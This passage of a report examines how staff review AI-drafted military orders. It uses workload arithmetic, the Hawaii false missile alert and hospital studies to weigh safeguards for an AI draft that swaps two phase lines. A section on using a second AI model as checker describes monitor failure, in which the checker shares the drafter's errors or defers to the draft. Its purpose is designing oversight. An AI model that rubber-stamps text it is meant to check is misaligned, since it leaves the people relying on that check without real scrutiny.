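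The Cigna case shows how management can encourage fast clicking. Cigna gave its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared, and the former executive who developed the system said that manual review would have meant hiring many more medical directors. A command creates a similar incentive if it praises a watch for clearing its queue and assigns no extra officers as the queue grows. Cigna's software applied a fixed list, however, so the case doesn't show how officers would treat orders written by a language model.

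The scorecards also showed that one medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if that doctor had done nothing else for eight hours every weekday, he or she would have had only about ten seconds for each claim. Similarly, a log of several hundred message releases may show that an officer cannot have read them all, even though the record of a single release cannot show whether the officer read that message.

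### The workload of a 12-hour watch

A rough calculation shows how quickly an officer could reach that point. The figures for the watch are illustrative, but the reading speed comes from research. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute, rounded here to 240.

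Suppose a watch officer receives 200 drafts of 300 words each during a 12-hour watch. At 240 words a minute, reading every draft once takes 250 minutes, or just over a third of the watch. Spending five seconds on each draft before clicking takes about 17 minutes. That saves almost four hours, which the officer could use for other duties, such as answering the radio and briefing the commander.

The estimate of 250 minutes is probably too low. Brysbaert's average is for ordinary prose, and an order full of grid references, times and abbreviations is likely to take longer to read. The estimate also allows no time to open another document. If the officer spends two more minutes comparing each draft with the original order, the total rises to 650 of the 720 minutes in the watch. Clinicians in one simulation spent 4.5 minutes editing each AI-drafted note, and at that rate 200 drafts would take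 15 hours.

The number of flawed messages that get through depends on three things: the number of drafts (N), the share of them that are flawed (e) and the share of flawed drafts that the officer catches (d). The expected number of flawed releases is

N × e × (1 − d).

Suppose 4 per cent of the assistant's drafts contain a flaw that matters. The table compares an officer who catches 90 per cent of those flaws with one who catches 40 per cent, for 200 drafts and for 400.

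| Drafts in the watch | Flawed drafts | Released if the officer catches 90% | Released if the officer catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| 400 | 16 | 1.6 | 9.6 |

With 200 drafts, the careful officer releases just under one flawed message per watch, and the hurried officer about five. Both catch rates are assumptions. The testers who approved a coding agent's commands caught far fewer than 40 per cent of the dangerous ones, though they had less at stake than an officer.

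Doubling the drafts would double the flawed releases if the catch rate stayed the same, but the rate will probably fall, because reading 400 drafts takes more than eight hours. If the extra work turns the careful officer into the hurried one, flawed releases rise twelvefold, from 0.8 to 9.6. To bring the figure back to 0.8, the assistant's error rate would have to fall from 4 per cent to a third of 1 per cent. A command that adopts a better assistant and then lets it write far more could therefore send more bad messages than before.

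The formula counts a wrong date in a parking notice the same as a wrong crossroads in a movement order. It also uses a single catch rate for every kind of flaw, although readers probably miss omissions more often than visible mistakes. Suppose four of the eight flawed drafts contain omissions, and the careful officer catches only 20 per cent of those. That officer reads every word and still releases 4 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.6 flawed messages instead of 0.8.

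### The false missile alert in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018 the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to mobile phones, televisions and radios across the state. One warning officer had sent the live alert with a few clicks during a drill.

Two official accounts appeared that month. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presented the early findings of staff at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018) reported the investigation that Oliveira, a retired brigadier general, carried out for the state. A later review by the Hawaii Department of Defense (2018) agreed with all of Oliveira's findings.

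The night supervisor decided to give the day shift an unannounced drill during the 8 a.m. handover. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing shift and was not in position to oversee it. The night supervisor then telephoned the watch centre, pretending to be US Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle used wording from the script for a real attack, including "this is not a drill".

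Three warning officers heard the recording over a speakerphone. The officer at the alert terminal later wrote of hearing "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and of believing the threat was real. The other two understood that it was a drill. Allied messages for training communications staff likewise carry the word DRILL at both ends, but such a label fails if someone misses it and the rest of the message contradicts it. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Botched missile alert inspires broad FCC recommendations*, the FCC later advised Hawaii to keep "This is not a drill" out of its tests.

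The officer opened a drop-down menu that listed test and live alerts together, and chose the live missile alert. A prompt appeared: "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The officer clicked "yes", and the alert went out at 8:07.

### Why the confirmation prompt did not stop it

An officer who believed that a missile was coming would naturally answer "yes", because the prompt only checked whether the officer wanted to send the alert. The officer was mistaken about the missile, and nothing on the screen could have corrected that.

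Wiley could not confirm that this happened, because the officer had refused to speak to the FCC. The officer might instead have known it was a drill and picked the wrong line in the menu. Wiley noted in support of the officer's account that the officer had correctly remembered hearing "This is not a drill". Oliveira reported that colleagues had doubted the officer's competence for years and said that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before.

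The prompt would also have been a poor safeguard against a slip. Its wording was the same for tests and live alerts, and it did not show the message text again. Civil Beat (2018) reports that staff had run the missile checklist 26 times, and that the agency had held six missile drills in the eight days before the false alert. These drills only simulated sirens and telephone calls, but staff used the actual alert software to send a test message to a federal gateway, so they had plenty of practice at clicking "yes". Wiley also found that ready-made templates let an officer click through the process without concentrating on the text.

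Investigators could establish which alert went out, when, and who sent it. They had to rely on the officer's written statement and colleagues' accounts to find out what the officer had believed, because the click would have been the same whether the officer thought the attack was real or clicked by mistake.

In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) testified to the US Senate on behalf of the FCC that a second officer's approval, which Hawaii did not require, would have prevented the alert. Only the sender had thought the attack was real. This argument depends on the second officer having heard or known something the first did not. If all three officers had misheard the recording, requiring a second approval might not have stopped the alert.

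### Why the correction took 38 minutes

The watch centre realised its mistake almost immediately. By 8:08 staff were telling people who rang that the alert was false. The agency first posted a notice on social media at 8:20, and did not send a correction through the system that had carried the alert until 8:45.

At about 8:12 a supervisor told the officer who had sent the alert to cancel it. The officer did not respond, so a colleague took over the mouse. The cancellation stopped equipment from repeating the alert to phones that had not yet received it. It did not remove the alert from anyone's screen or tell anyone that they were safe.

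To correct the false alert, the agency needed a new message, and it had neither a template nor a procedure for one. Its planners had already noticed that the checklist lacked an "all clear" step. At 8:27 staff discussed which kind of message to send. They wrongly believed they had to consult the Federal Emergency Management Agency first. Once they got through, the discussion took 45 seconds. A staff member began preparing the correction at 8:31, and it went out 14 minutes later. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* concluded that reasonable safeguards and procedures would have prevented both the false alert and the delay.

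The case has limited bearing on AI drafting. The agency used no AI, people had written the alert in advance, and the officer, by their own account, meant to send it, so the case provides no evidence about officers who approve a machine's drafts without reading them.

It does show the limits of asking people whether they are sure. If a false report convinces the captain that the road is closed, the captain will confirm the fuel order however clearly the prompt describes it. A prompt that names the new crossroads could help the captain catch a slip, such as choosing the wrong draft from a list, but it would not reveal that the road is open.

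The delay also matters because a military message is just as hard to take back. Under the Board's rules, only the originating authority can cancel a message once the receiving station has accepted it. The releasing officer can send a correction for a small change, but for a long one it is better to cancel the message and start again. Either way, somebody has to write and release another message while the fuel trucks may already be moving. One-click release speeds up the first message, but it doesn't help the command notice a mistake or decide who should correct it.

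### When fast release is justified

A quick click can still be a proper release. If a captain chose the new crossroads, discussed the timing with the sergeant, told the assistant to add the military police and read the final version, the captain has already made the judgements that the first six duties require, and the click needs to take only a second. Repeating the review would add delay and probably catch little.

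This defence holds only if the captain has seen the version that goes out. If the assistant rewrites the whole order to add one line about the police, it may change other lines that the captain has already checked. The captain would then approve the order confident that they knew it well, though parts of it had changed.

If the order goes wrong, the careful captain still has no more proof of having checked it than a careless one would.

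Empty approval is older than single-click release. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), a US Army War College study, describes officers who routinely signed for things they had not done. After discussions with scores of officers and some civilians across the Army, Wong and Gerras concluded that an officer's signature and word had become "tools to maneuver through the Army bureaucracy" instead of signs of honesty.

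Wong and Gerras blame overload for this. They cite a 2002 study that found company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. In 2012 Army inspectors visited 16 locations and found none where companies preparing to deploy could complete every mandatory task. Officers could seldom realistically report that a task had not been done, so they decided which tasks to do and which only to report as done.

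Those signatures mostly certified training and administrative tasks, not messages, and the discussions were not a representative survey. But the watch officer could face the same problem. If proper review of 200 drafts takes 15 hours, the officer cannot do it in a 12-hour watch. A command that returns to paper signatures without reducing the number of drafts should expect its officers to sign messages without reading them.

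The strongest argument for fast release is that delay can kill. ACP 121 relaxes its procedures for the most urgent reports. A first report of enemy contact should give what the observer has seen, where it is, where it is going and when, but an observer who lacks some of these details must still report. If the enemy already knows the observer has seen it, or could soon do damage, speed matters more than security. Lack of authentication should not stop a station from relaying such a report to higher authority.

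Hawaii's checklist was similarly urgent, listing the public alert among the tasks for the first five minutes. Had the missile been real, any time spent finding a second officer would have left people less time to take shelter. The false alert also shows that slow release can do harm, because people kept believing in the attack while staff sought advice they did not need.

But urgency rarely justifies releasing a message unread. The Board requires Flash messages to be brief, and an officer reading 240 words a minute can read a 40-word contact report in ten seconds. A long queue causes much more delay. If 40 routine drafts of 300 words are ahead of the report and the officer reads them in order, the report waits 50 minutes. Sorting the queue by precedence would bring the report to the top, provided the assistant had marked its precedence correctly.

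## Ways to make the releaser check the message

Under a battalion's operation order, B Company moves north and halts on phase line BIRCH at 1800. Phase line CEDAR is two kilometres further north, and the artillery may fire beyond it without asking the battalion first. At 1400 the captain decides that the company should reach BIRCH an hour earlier and asks the assistant for a fragmentary order. The draft has the right time but swaps the two lines, so B Company halts on CEDAR and the artillery may fire beyond BIRCH. The company would stop two kilometres inside the area where the artillery may fire without asking.

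With one-click release, the captain sees the right company, the right time and two real phase lines, and sends the order at 14:02. No later step is meant to catch the mistake, though B Company's commander might notice it when marking the halt on a map. Combined Communications-Electronics Board rules let a recipient ask the originator to verify part of a message, but the commander might simply obey the order.

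A command can add checks before and after the releaser clicks to send a message. Nobody appears to have tested any of them on military orders, so most of the evidence comes from hospitals, airports and laboratories, and much of it is mixed. The check most worth adding against this error is probably a display that marks every change from the previous order. It takes about a minute to read and would show two changes that the captain never asked for.

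### Filling in the boxes by hand

The message program could leave the addressees, precedence and classification blank and disable the "Release" button until the captain has entered all three. The assistant's suggestions should appear only afterwards, because otherwise the captain will copy them, and the program should mark any differences.

A large hospital trial suggests that typing a patient's details prevents more errors than clicking to confirm them. Staff who order drugs or tests by computer sometimes do so in the wrong patient's record. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) tested two checks against having no extra check, across 4,028 staff and 901,776 ordering sessions. One check showed the patient's name, gender and age and asked for a single click, while the other made the user type the patient's initials, gender and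 age, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*. The click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16 per cent, and typing reduced them by about 40 per cent.

The researchers counted orders that someone withdrew within ten minutes and then placed for a different patient, so they missed any wrong order that nobody noticed. A smaller project, *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016), recorded a 35 per cent fall over eight weeks with the same kind of typing. The extra typing took between 4 and 6.6 seconds an order in the two hospital projects. At 6.6 seconds each, 200 messages would take 22 minutes of a watch, although choosing addressees takes longer than typing initials.

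Typing draws attention only to what the person types. The captain could fill in all three boxes correctly without looking at either phase line.

A restriction that slows people down can also backfire. American safety guidance once recommended that hospital software let staff open only one patient's record at a time. According to *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, a randomised trial and several other studies found no fewer wrong-patient errors, and staff reported workarounds such as using a colleague's log-in. The guidance no longer includes the recommendation. If officers on a busy watch shared log-ins to save time, the command would lose its record of who released each message.

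### Answering before the draft appears

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. For instance, the captain might have to enter the halt line from memory before the draft opens.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, with advice from a simulated AI that was right three times in four. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice with an explanation followed it 64 per cent of the time. Forcing functions, which are designed to make people think before accepting advice, reduced that to 48 per cent. But on the same pictures, people with no AI found the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those with AI and forcing functions and 8 per cent for those with AI alone and its explanations.

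The benefit of answering first can also disappear once people see the AI's answer. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 people judge three criminal cases from witness statements, with an AI that was wrong about the last one. On that case, 66 per cent of those who answered first were right, against 37 per cent of those who had already seen the AI's verdict. Those who had answered first then saw the verdict and had to confirm or change their answer. Only 43 per cent of them were right after this step, against 34 per cent of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. On the two cases where the AI was right, people who saw its verdict first did better.

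Other experiments found no benefit. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing measures did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors difficult cases and an assistant built on GPT-4. Doctors who consulted it first scored 85 per cent and those who answered first scored 82 per cent, a difference that was again not significant.

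*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most like reviewing an order. The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft, and planted errors in three of them. Some participants first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some answered "what if" questions about changing a step, some answered both kinds and some answered neither. According to the summary, the assumptions questions reduced over-reliance most, but the difference was significant only against the "what if" questions, not against having no questions. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of judging the drafts correctly than the group without questions. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, although those questions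 did not improve their performance.

A command should therefore expect little from a pop-up that asks the captain to reflect. Software that keeps the captain's first answer and compares it with the draft might work better. If the captain typed BIRCH, the program could block an order to halt on CEDAR until the captain had resolved the difference. This check would take a few seconds, but it is untested and practical only for one or two facts per order.

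### Showing sources and changes

The program could also show the source of each fact beside the draft and mark whatever differs from the order in force. In the B Company order, the captain asked for one change but would see three marked: the time and both phase lines.

An ordinary comparison program should mark the changes, since an assistant that lists its own changes could leave some out. A fragmentary order contains only the parts that change, so the program has to apply them to the full order and compare the result with the current version. The display is less effective at revealing omissions, because if the assistant wrongly writes "No change" for the military police, the program will correctly show no change there.

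Sources help only if they are quick to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise treats checking as a trade-off between effort and benefit. A link to a 40-page order would be little use to the captain, who needs to see the sentence about BIRCH next to the draft without clicking anything.

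A picture may be quicker still. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers more than 2.5 million orders for 71,851 patients. Staff placed fewer orders for the wrong patient when the record displayed a photograph, and it took them no extra time. The study was not randomised, so patients with photographs may have differed in other ways. For a military order, the equivalent is a map that ordinary software draws from the draft, which would show B Company inside the artillery's area.

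Better names, chosen before anyone starts drafting, could help prevent errors. Newborns in intensive care often had names such as "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson". When one hospital added the mother's first name, as in "Wendysgirl Jackson", the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36 per cent, according to Columbia University, though the study compared orders before and after the change without a control group. A battalion could number its phase lines in the order that units reach them. The releaser could then see, even without a map, that something looks wrong if a company is halting on line 3 while the guns fire beyond line 2.

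### A named validator for each kind of product

The three captains from the 101st Airborne, whose section chiefs caught inverted phase lines in AI drafts, recommend "named validators by product class" in their Modern War Institute article. The battalion's logistics officer might validate supply orders. The fire support officer, who coordinates the artillery with the battalion's movements, would validate anything that affects where the guns may fire.

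That officer has an advantage over the captain because the artillery's limits are already on the fire support map. An order that moves the limit from CEDAR to BIRCH conflicts with the map even if it reads well. However, the only evidence for this measure is the brigade's own account.

The check might take four minutes, but finding the validator could take much longer, so each shift needs a named deputy. Drafters choose the approvers in Isode's Harrier, so administrators would have to set the list themselves, or the assistant could leave the fire support officer off it. The message format can carry a review deadline and an expiry time for the draft. An expiry time would stop the captain from releasing a draft that was correct two hours ago but may now be out of date.

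### A second approval for the gravest messages

A command could require two people to approve any order that moves troops near a limit on artillery fire. Hospitals have long used a similar rule for children's medicines, with discouraging results.

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 doses. Nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 of the checks (1 per cent) were independent. In 92.5 per cent of cases, the first nurse gave the second some information that might influence the check. Double-checking these doses had no significant association with errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95 per cent interval 0.65 to 1.21) or with how serious they could have been.

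Where the rules let nurses choose whether to double-check, they did so for about a quarter of the doses, and errors in those doses were less likely (odds ratio 0.71) and less serious. Perhaps nurses took more care over checks they had chosen to make, but the study was observational, so the reason is not established. Double-checks took an average of 6.4 minutes.

Other evidence for double-checking is no stronger. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses after double-checking and 2.98 after single-checking, but the original researchers doubted that the difference mattered in practice. It also warns that a second checker can dilute responsibility. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30 per cent lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking,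 but cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to prefer it to single-checking. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, add that nurses often skip the second check when they are busy with other work.

A second approval adds little beyond a six-minute delay and another name unless the operations officer checks the message independently. If the captain says "I've only changed the time", the operations officer will look at the time. The operations officer should instead start from the original order and the captain's request, work out where B Company ought to halt, and only then open the draft. The program should also hide any earlier approvals.

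### A delay for recalling the message

The program could hold a released order for two minutes so that the captain or anyone else in the operations centre could stop it. People notice some of their own mistakes quickly. Using the ten-minute measure, Adelman and colleagues estimated that staff at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. The measure can't show what share of all mistakes people notice, because it detects only the ones they withdrew.

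A two-minute hold would do little to help B Company. The captain believes the order is right and has no reason to recheck it, so somebody else would have to notice the problem in that time. A hold is more useful against slips, such as sending the wrong draft. A command should not apply one to Flash messages.

The evidence for making people wait before they can answer is poor. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which an enforced delay did not stop people from missing rare targets.

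### Planting known errors

Airport screeners seldom see a real weapon, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this shows screeners threats more often and gives them feedback they would otherwise rarely get. Supervisors also use the results to decide who needs more training.

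Becker and colleagues tested the principle with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only one real screen in ten contained a T. When the researchers added 50 screens with feedback to 250 real ones, the students found more of the real Ts, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment with two targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often the researchers had planted it.

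Planting spelling mistakes in orders would teach the captain to find spelling mistakes, so the battalion would have to plant swapped phase lines, wrong times and missing tasks instead. If the captain released an order with a planted error, the program would stop the order and show the captain the error.

Four planted orders among a watch's 200 drafts would add about five minutes of reading. The students saw a far higher proportion, so four may be too few to make officers more attentive. Even so, after 25 watches the battalion would have 100 results and would know what share of planted errors its officers catch. The main danger is that a planted order is sent. The mail server has to recognise and block these orders by a mark that the assistant cannot remove, and the staff should stop planting them during a real emergency.

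### Checking messages after release

The Board's rule that supervisors regularly examine transmitted messages suits AI drafts, but under that rule they check whether people followed procedure, and the swapped order would pass. The supervisor also needs to compare each sampled message with the order and map it was drafted from, and to record which version of the assistant wrote it.

A small random sample of sent orders can easily miss errors. If 4 per cent of orders contain an error, a sample of 20 has a 56 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.96²⁰), and checking it takes 100 minutes at five minutes per order. A daily sample is therefore a poor way to find a particular bad order but a reasonable way to measure the error rate over several weeks.

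A search of the message log takes almost no work. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) reviews 15 papers on such searches in hospitals. According to Columbia University, before hospitals used these searches, voluntary reports had suggested about nine wrong-patient orders a year at an average hospital, but a search at one large centre found more than 5,000. A battalion could list every order that it cancelled or corrected within ten minutes. The search would miss the phase-line order unless somebody had noticed the swap and corrected it.

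### Using MINIMIZE to limit drafts

All these checks take time, and an assistant can easily write more than officers can check. MINIMIZE, the emergency procedure for reducing traffic, offers one way to limit the number of messages. While it is in force, the Board has releasing officers ask whether immediate operations would suffer without the message, and whether it is vital or in a category that the commander has exempted. If a message passes, the officer adds the words "NOT WITHSTANDING MINIMIZE" below the signature, and the communications centre rejects any message without them. Other necessary information goes by post or courier. Officers may not hold it to send later, because the backlog could overload the network.

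The procedure protects communication circuits, but a headquarters with an AI assistant is more likely to run short of attention than of circuit capacity. A commander could apply the same questions to drafts before they enter the captain's queue. Summaries and reminders would go on a shared page that people read when they need to. The captain should type the exemption by hand, since an assistant could add it to every message.

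Cutting a watch's 200 drafts to 80 would reduce reading and checking time from 650 minutes to 260. No trial shows how officers would use the time saved. The Board warns commanders not to impose MINIMIZE indiscriminately or too early, so a permanent limit on the assistant's output should be a rule separate from MINIMIZE.

### A second AI as checker

Another AI model could compare the draft with the original order and the captain's request, and report anything that changed without a reason. It should find the swapped lines within seconds, and it would check the two-hundredth draft the same way as the first. It could also look for omissions by listing every unit that had a task under the old plan and checking that each still has a sensible one.

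However, the two models may make the same mistake. If both are given the same false report or outdated order, both will treat it as correct. Models trained on similar text may also misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Suppose four drafts in 100 contain an error. If the checker catches 90 per cent of them, 0.4 remain. If it misses half of them because it would make the same errors, and catches 90 per cent of the rest, 2.2 remain.

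A checker can also defer to the text it is checking. Everett and colleagues instructed their assistant to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it relied on those answers anyway. This was an exploratory finding about an AI reading a human's work, but a model reading another model's draft could do the same. A safer design has the checker work out the halt line from the original order and the request, without seeing the draft, and then has an ordinary program compare the checker's answer with the draft.

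Using a model from another company might reduce the overlap, but the battalion would have to test that on errors its own assistant has made. Errors invented by the staff might be ones that only one of the models would make.

The checker should not correct the draft. The Board does not let communications centres alter a message before transmission. They must refer it back to the releasing officer. The same rule would keep the checker from replacing one wrong phase line with another after the captain has read the draft for the last time.

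### The B Company order with the checks in place

The table shows the checks applied to the swapped phase lines. The six-minute figure for a second approval comes from the hospital study, and the other times are estimates.

| Check | Who does it | Would it find the swap? | Minutes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the original order and request | Second AI | Probably | Under 1 |
| Addressees, precedence and classification by hand | Captain | No | 1 |
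| Marked changes, with a map | Captain | Very likely | 1 |
| Validation | Fire support officer | Very likely | 4 |
| Second approval | Operations officer | Only if the check is independent | 6 |
| Hold before transmission | Anyone in the operations centre | Unlikely | 2 |
| Sample of sent messages | Supervisor | Only if the sample includes it, and too late | None |

Suppose the second AI misses the error. The captain fills in the boxes by 14:03 and at 14:04 sees three marked changes instead of one. The assistant corrects the draft, and the captain finishes checking the new version by 14:06. The fire support officer approves it at 14:10 and the operations officer at 14:16. The order goes out at 14:18, 16 minutes later than with one click.

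If the captain had overlooked the marks, the fire support officer would probably have found the swap by 14:08. Correcting it then would have taken more work, because the captain would have had to check the new draft before the fire support officer looked at it again.

B Company has to be on BIRCH at 1700, almost three hours after the captain asked for the order. Under the Army's one-third rule, the battalion can use about an hour of that, which is enough for the 16 minutes of checks. If the company had to be there by 1500, the battalion would have only about 19 minutes, and the checks would use nearly all of them. In that case, the captain should drop the second approval and the hold, which take eight minutes and are less likely to catch this error than the marked changes or the fire support officer.
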